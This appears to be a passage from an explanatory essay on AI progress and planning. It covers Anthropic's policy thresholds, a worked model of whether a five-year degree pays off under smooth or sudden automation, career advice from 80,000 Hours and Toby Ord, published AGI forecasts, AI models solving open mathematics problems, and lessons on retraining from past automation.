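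A jump can still be dangerous because of what the new model can do. The policy has separate thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. These thresholds apply whether the model arrives on trend or years early.

Anthropic could have made the acceleration rule easier to check by choosing an index and fixing the old rate in advance. It would then have had to replace the index whenever the tests became too easy for models, and people could have disputed each replacement. The company writes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

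Even with an early alarm, the planner has to respond quickly. In the example, suppose the planner needs four months to detect the doubled slope and four more to respond. By then the index has risen 16 points instead of 8, or 24 if the slope doubles again in month four. Anthropic's risk reports can be six months apart, and an outside reviewer may need another month. Projects to prevent the theft of models have to start long before the threshold, as Anthropic's did. The company could stop a training run almost immediately, but its policy requires a delay only if it has a clear lead or if its competitors have strong safety measures that it can't yet match.

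## Choosing a degree or career

Anthropic can revise its policy every few months, but a student who starts a five-year degree in 2027 won't graduate until 2032. By then AI may do much of the work the degree prepares people for, and the student has to choose long before anyone knows how much.

### Two futures for a five-year degree

Two hypothetical futures for the same profession illustrate the difference. In the smooth future, AI takes over 6.7% of the remaining work each year. Everyone can watch its share grow, and it reaches half after ten years. In the sudden future, AI does none of the work until the day it can do all of it, and the chance of that day coming is 6.7% in any year. That day has a 50% chance of coming within ten years and a 29% chance of coming before the student graduates.

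| Years of study completed | Smooth: share of the work AI does | Sudden: chance that AI takes over before graduation, if it hasn't yet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 29% |
| 1 | 7% | 24% |
| 2 | 13% | 19% |
| 3 | 19% | 13% |
| 4 | 24% | 7% |

Suppose the degree costs $30,000 a year in fees and lost pay, then adds $30,000 a year to the graduate's earnings for forty years, reduced in proportion to the share of the work that AI does. In both futures, the extra pay averages about $287,000, compared with a cost of $150,000, so the degree is worth starting on average. The average gain is slightly higher in the sudden future because a student who is still enrolled when the change comes can stop paying.

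The risk is very different in the two futures. If technology advances smoothly, the graduate recovers the cost of the degree about ten years after finishing. If it advances in a jump, there is an even chance that the degree never pays for itself, because it does so only if the jump doesn't come for at least ten years. A student with savings might accept those odds, while one who has to borrow the whole cost might prefer a shorter course.

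Delaying enrolment for a year to see what happens would help little. In the sudden future, a year without the change doesn't affect the odds that it comes the next year. Students who have already started have more reason to continue with each year they complete, because there is less time left for the change to happen before they finish. With one year left, they have a 93% chance of finishing before it happens.

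Whether AI advances smoothly or suddenly matters more for the graduate's plans to switch to other work. If it advanced smoothly, they could wait until AI did 40% of the work, in about seven years, and then retrain in the evenings while still employed. If it advanced suddenly, they would have to prepare beforehand or retrain after losing the job. If keeping up a second skill would get them back to work a year sooner, and that year is worth $30,000, it would be worth spending about $2,000 a year on the skill from the start.

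Real pay may not fall in proportion to AI's share of the work. Benjamin Todd, who scored the AI forecasts described earlier, discussed radiologists in a May 2026 interview at 80,000 Hours, the careers charity he co-founded. He pointed out that they spend only about a third of their time analysing images, and that their employment has risen even though AI is good at reading scans. If partial automation makes the remaining work more valuable, graduates in the smooth future could earn more than in the illustration, while those in the sudden future would get no such period of higher pay.

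AI's share of a job could also grow smoothly without giving a student useful warning. In Todd's example, AI does 0.5% of a job in the first year and its share grows eightfold a year. It does 4% in the second year, 32% in the third and nearly everything in the fourth. A student who enrolled in the first year would probably notice nothing until the third, and the job would be almost gone before graduation.

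### Advice to hurry and advice to keep studying

In 2025 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI, and admitted that it was "taking a bet" that might not pay off. In *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do*, it argues that computing power and research staff can't keep growing at their present rates for long, so either AI reaches roughly human level within about five years or progress slows considerably. It therefore advises people with experience to apply soon for jobs that reduce AI's risks. It says those under 24 should usually concentrate on building skills and contacts, and everyone should have a backup plan.

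According to the guide, the most useful period for such work will likely last between 4 and 15 years, and a year of training that makes someone 30% more productive is probably worthwhile. If n years are left, the training is worthwhile when 1.3 × (n − 1) is greater than n, or when more than about four years and four months remain. By the same reasoning, a five-year degree would have to double the student's productivity if ten useful years were left, and raise it by half if fifteen were left. Some degrees may do this, but it is a much more demanding requirement.

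80,000 Hours' *How not to lose your job to AI*, which Todd wrote in June 2025, advises caution about long training such as PhDs and medicine. It still recommends that most people finish college, and warns against dropping out without an offer of paid work. By 2026 Todd thought AI might automate its own research within a couple of years, but he advised students against planning only for that case. Someone who spends ten years working their way up in government might have 10 to 100 times as much influence as a new graduate. If there is a 50% chance that this influence comes too late to matter, a tenfold gain is still worth fivefold on average. These multiples are guesses, and they apply to people who want to influence how AI develops. A student who mainly wants a secure income has less reason to hurry.

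The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that people working on AI's risks probably undervalue projects that take five years or more, including PhDs and major career changes. He gives a one in five chance that AI will transform the world within five years, so a book that needs five years to have an effect keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord accepts that early work has an extra advantage because fewer people are doing it now. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for AI.

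His 80% figure is too generous for most degrees, which pay off over a whole career. In the illustration, the student has a 71% chance of graduating before the sudden change, but on average collects only 24% of the extra pay that forty years of work would bring.

In *College life with short AGI timelines*, a recent Harvard graduate describes the drawbacks of planning for human-level AI to arrive early. The student's median estimate of the time until human-level AI fell from 20 years to 3 during college, then rose to 5. Someone who expects a career of less than ten years has little time to benefit from a broad education, so the student avoided most difficult courses and did AI safety research instead. This went well overall, but the graduate now regrets skipping some advanced statistics. When friends wanted to drop out, the graduate asked what they would do instead.

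Others who take AI seriously give similar advice. A reply to a student in *How do I plan my life in a world with rapid AI development?* strongly discourages dropping out without an excellent alternative. A commenter on *Should i drop uni, because of AI?* dropped out because of AI but advises against it, since progress may turn out to be slow. The two sides disagree more about starting a PhD than about finishing a first degree.

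They also disagree about which skills will last. In Fortune's *Is a college degree still worth it?*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey still recommends a degree because it teaches students to deal with people, be creative and handle complex situations. But Frey and a colleague had predicted years earlier that social and creative work would resist automation, and by 2025 therapy chatbots were among the most popular uses of AI. Around 2015, 80,000 Hours told people to learn to code, just before demand soared, but ten years later it considered coding's future uncertain. Its advice was good for about a decade, only a quarter of a forty-year career.

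### Forecasts of different events

Published forecasts describe different events, so the twenty-year gap between them isn't necessarily a disagreement. The first four in the table are from Ord's essay, and the last two are from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Forecaster | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | 2030 |
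| Dwarkesh Patel | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 |
| Toby Ord | AI doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals | 2038 |
| Ege Erdil | AI fully automates remote work | 2045 |
| Superforecasters | AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 |
| AI experts | Same as above | 2050 |

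The survey's event happens only when most of the panel agrees that AI on sale beats the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every such occupation. A single occupation in which AI falls short could therefore delay the event for years after AI had taken over the student's own occupation. But the AI can cost up to five times as much as a person and still qualify, and at that price many employers would keep their staff.

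The survey's medians also apply only if the event happens before 2100, and the median expert gives that an 80% chance. If it does, the experts put a 25% chance on it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance on it happening by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Someone who graduates in 2032 and works for forty years would therefore probably see the event before retiring.

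Forecasts of AI milestones within a few years often concern AI research. The AI Futures Project, for example, now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The group's earlier *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecast an "automated coder", defined as AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Such AI would matter a great deal to a computer science student, but it might take years to affect a nurse.

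Forecasts also change much faster than anyone can finish a degree. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that he recorded a video about why experts expected AI later than before, but opinion reversed before he published it. The Forecasting Research Institute finished its survey in May, months before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Students can't change degrees with every revision, so it is safer to choose one that would still be useful if the forecast date moved by ten years.

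### A problem that the next model may solve

Researchers have to decide whether to work on a problem that a better model may soon solve for them. In the influential essay *The Bitter Lesson*, machine learning pioneer Richard Sutton (2019) argued that AI researchers usually plan as if computing power were fixed, although far more becomes available over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project". They build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first, but then a simpler method that can use more computing power overtakes it.

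In chess, many researchers had tried to copy how people understand the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on searching an enormous number of moves. Something similar happened in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton therefore recommends working on search and learning, the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows.

Sutton's essay is more useful for choosing what to work on than for deciding when to work on it. Go went through the same change about twenty years after chess. A Go researcher who had learned the lesson in 1997 would have known which methods would eventually win, but might have spent half a career waiting for enough computing power to use them. He also grants that human knowledge always helps in the short term, so someone who needs a working program next year may be right to use it.

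By 2026 the wait could be much shorter. In *Claude's Cycles*, the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released only three weeks earlier, had solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks. He was delighted, but a doctoral student whose thesis depended on solving the problem would have needed a new topic.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers tested a later model on questions about the sizes of sets formed by adding numbers. He reports in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* (2026) that, in under two hours and with no mathematical help from him, the model produced a result good enough for a reasonable PhD chapter. The result greatly improved a bound that followed from the work of Isaac Rajagopal, an MIT student. Rajagopal wrote that he would have been proud to find the main idea after a week or two of thought. His own work was still useful,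 because the model relied heavily on it.

Suppose a problem would take a researcher twelve months, and a new model is due in six. If the chance that the model solves it immediately is q, waiting for the model delays the answer by 6 × (1 − q) months on average and saves 6 × q months of work. At a 50% chance, both are three months. At 90%, waiting delays the answer by less than three weeks and saves more than five months of work. In the meantime, the researcher can work on a problem that the model is less likely to solve.

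Waiting also has drawbacks that this calculation leaves out. Scientific American describes two groups that used AI to reach the same result in quantum cryptography almost simultaneously. A researcher who waits for the next model may find that someone else has used it first. The current model may also be good enough. *Even more on AI and math* reports that its author failed to get ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to solve an open problem he had first posted in 2015, but a colleague then succeeded with the same model.

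For a student, solving a problem may matter less than learning how to solve it. Supervisors used to start new students on easy open problems, and Gowers thinks AI has largely ended this in his field. He expects mathematical research to be unrecognizable by 2029, the earliest that someone starting a PhD in the next academic year could finish. But he still sees value in the training, because people who have solved hard problems themselves will probably be better at solving them with AI. In *Use of AI in mathematical research*, Etingof (2026) compares a student who gets AI to do the exercises to a runner who trains for a marathon on a motorcycle.

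If Gowers is right about the training, a student can start a PhD without knowing when the next model will arrive. A narrow thesis question is riskier than the degree itself, so the student should choose a topic with several possible questions and be ready to drop any of them.

### One career and many chances to change it

A large organisation can spread its risk, but a person usually has only one career at a time. Suppose a foundation pays for ten students in ten professions, each with an independent 29% chance of sudden automation before graduation. The chance that all ten lose their professions is about one in 200,000, but each student still faces a 29% chance. The foundation's risk is higher than this suggests, though, because one general AI system could automate several professions at once.

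A person can often change direction more cheaply than a company can. In the illustration, a student who leaves after a year has spent $30,000 and owes nothing for the other four, whereas an AI company that signs a five-year lease for a data centre may have to pay for all of it. Todd says that 80,000 Hours has seen many people move into work on AI's risks within months by taking a short course, talking to people in the field and completing a small project. These are success stories, and he admits that many of the jobs are very competitive. Someone with children or debts may be unable to make the same change.

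Past automation gives some idea of what happens when a job changes gradually. After cash machines spread in the 1990s, the average American bank branch went from 21 tellers to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers grew until 2008. The tellers who stayed spent less time counting money and more time talking to customers, a skill they could learn at work. Online banking then let customers avoid branches, and teller employment fell. These totals don't show how well the tellers who lost their jobs retrained. South Korea moved most of its workers out of farming within a generation, but much of that change may have come from young people choosing other work rather than farmers retraining.

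Retraining is probably harder after a sudden change, because many people look for new work at the same time. Todd expects jobs that are easy to learn, such as waiting tables, to attract so many newcomers that wages may rise no faster than in the rest of the economy. An influx can also hurt people already in the job, as it did in London's taxi trade. Drivers once had to memorise the city's streets, but apps made the job much easier to enter. By Todd's figures, the number of drivers tripled and their pay fell by about 20%. In Virginia, electricians who can work on data centres have had large pay rises, partly because the trade takes a long time to learn. Long training is risky when AI may take over the work, but it protects those who have finished it from a sudden rush of competitors.
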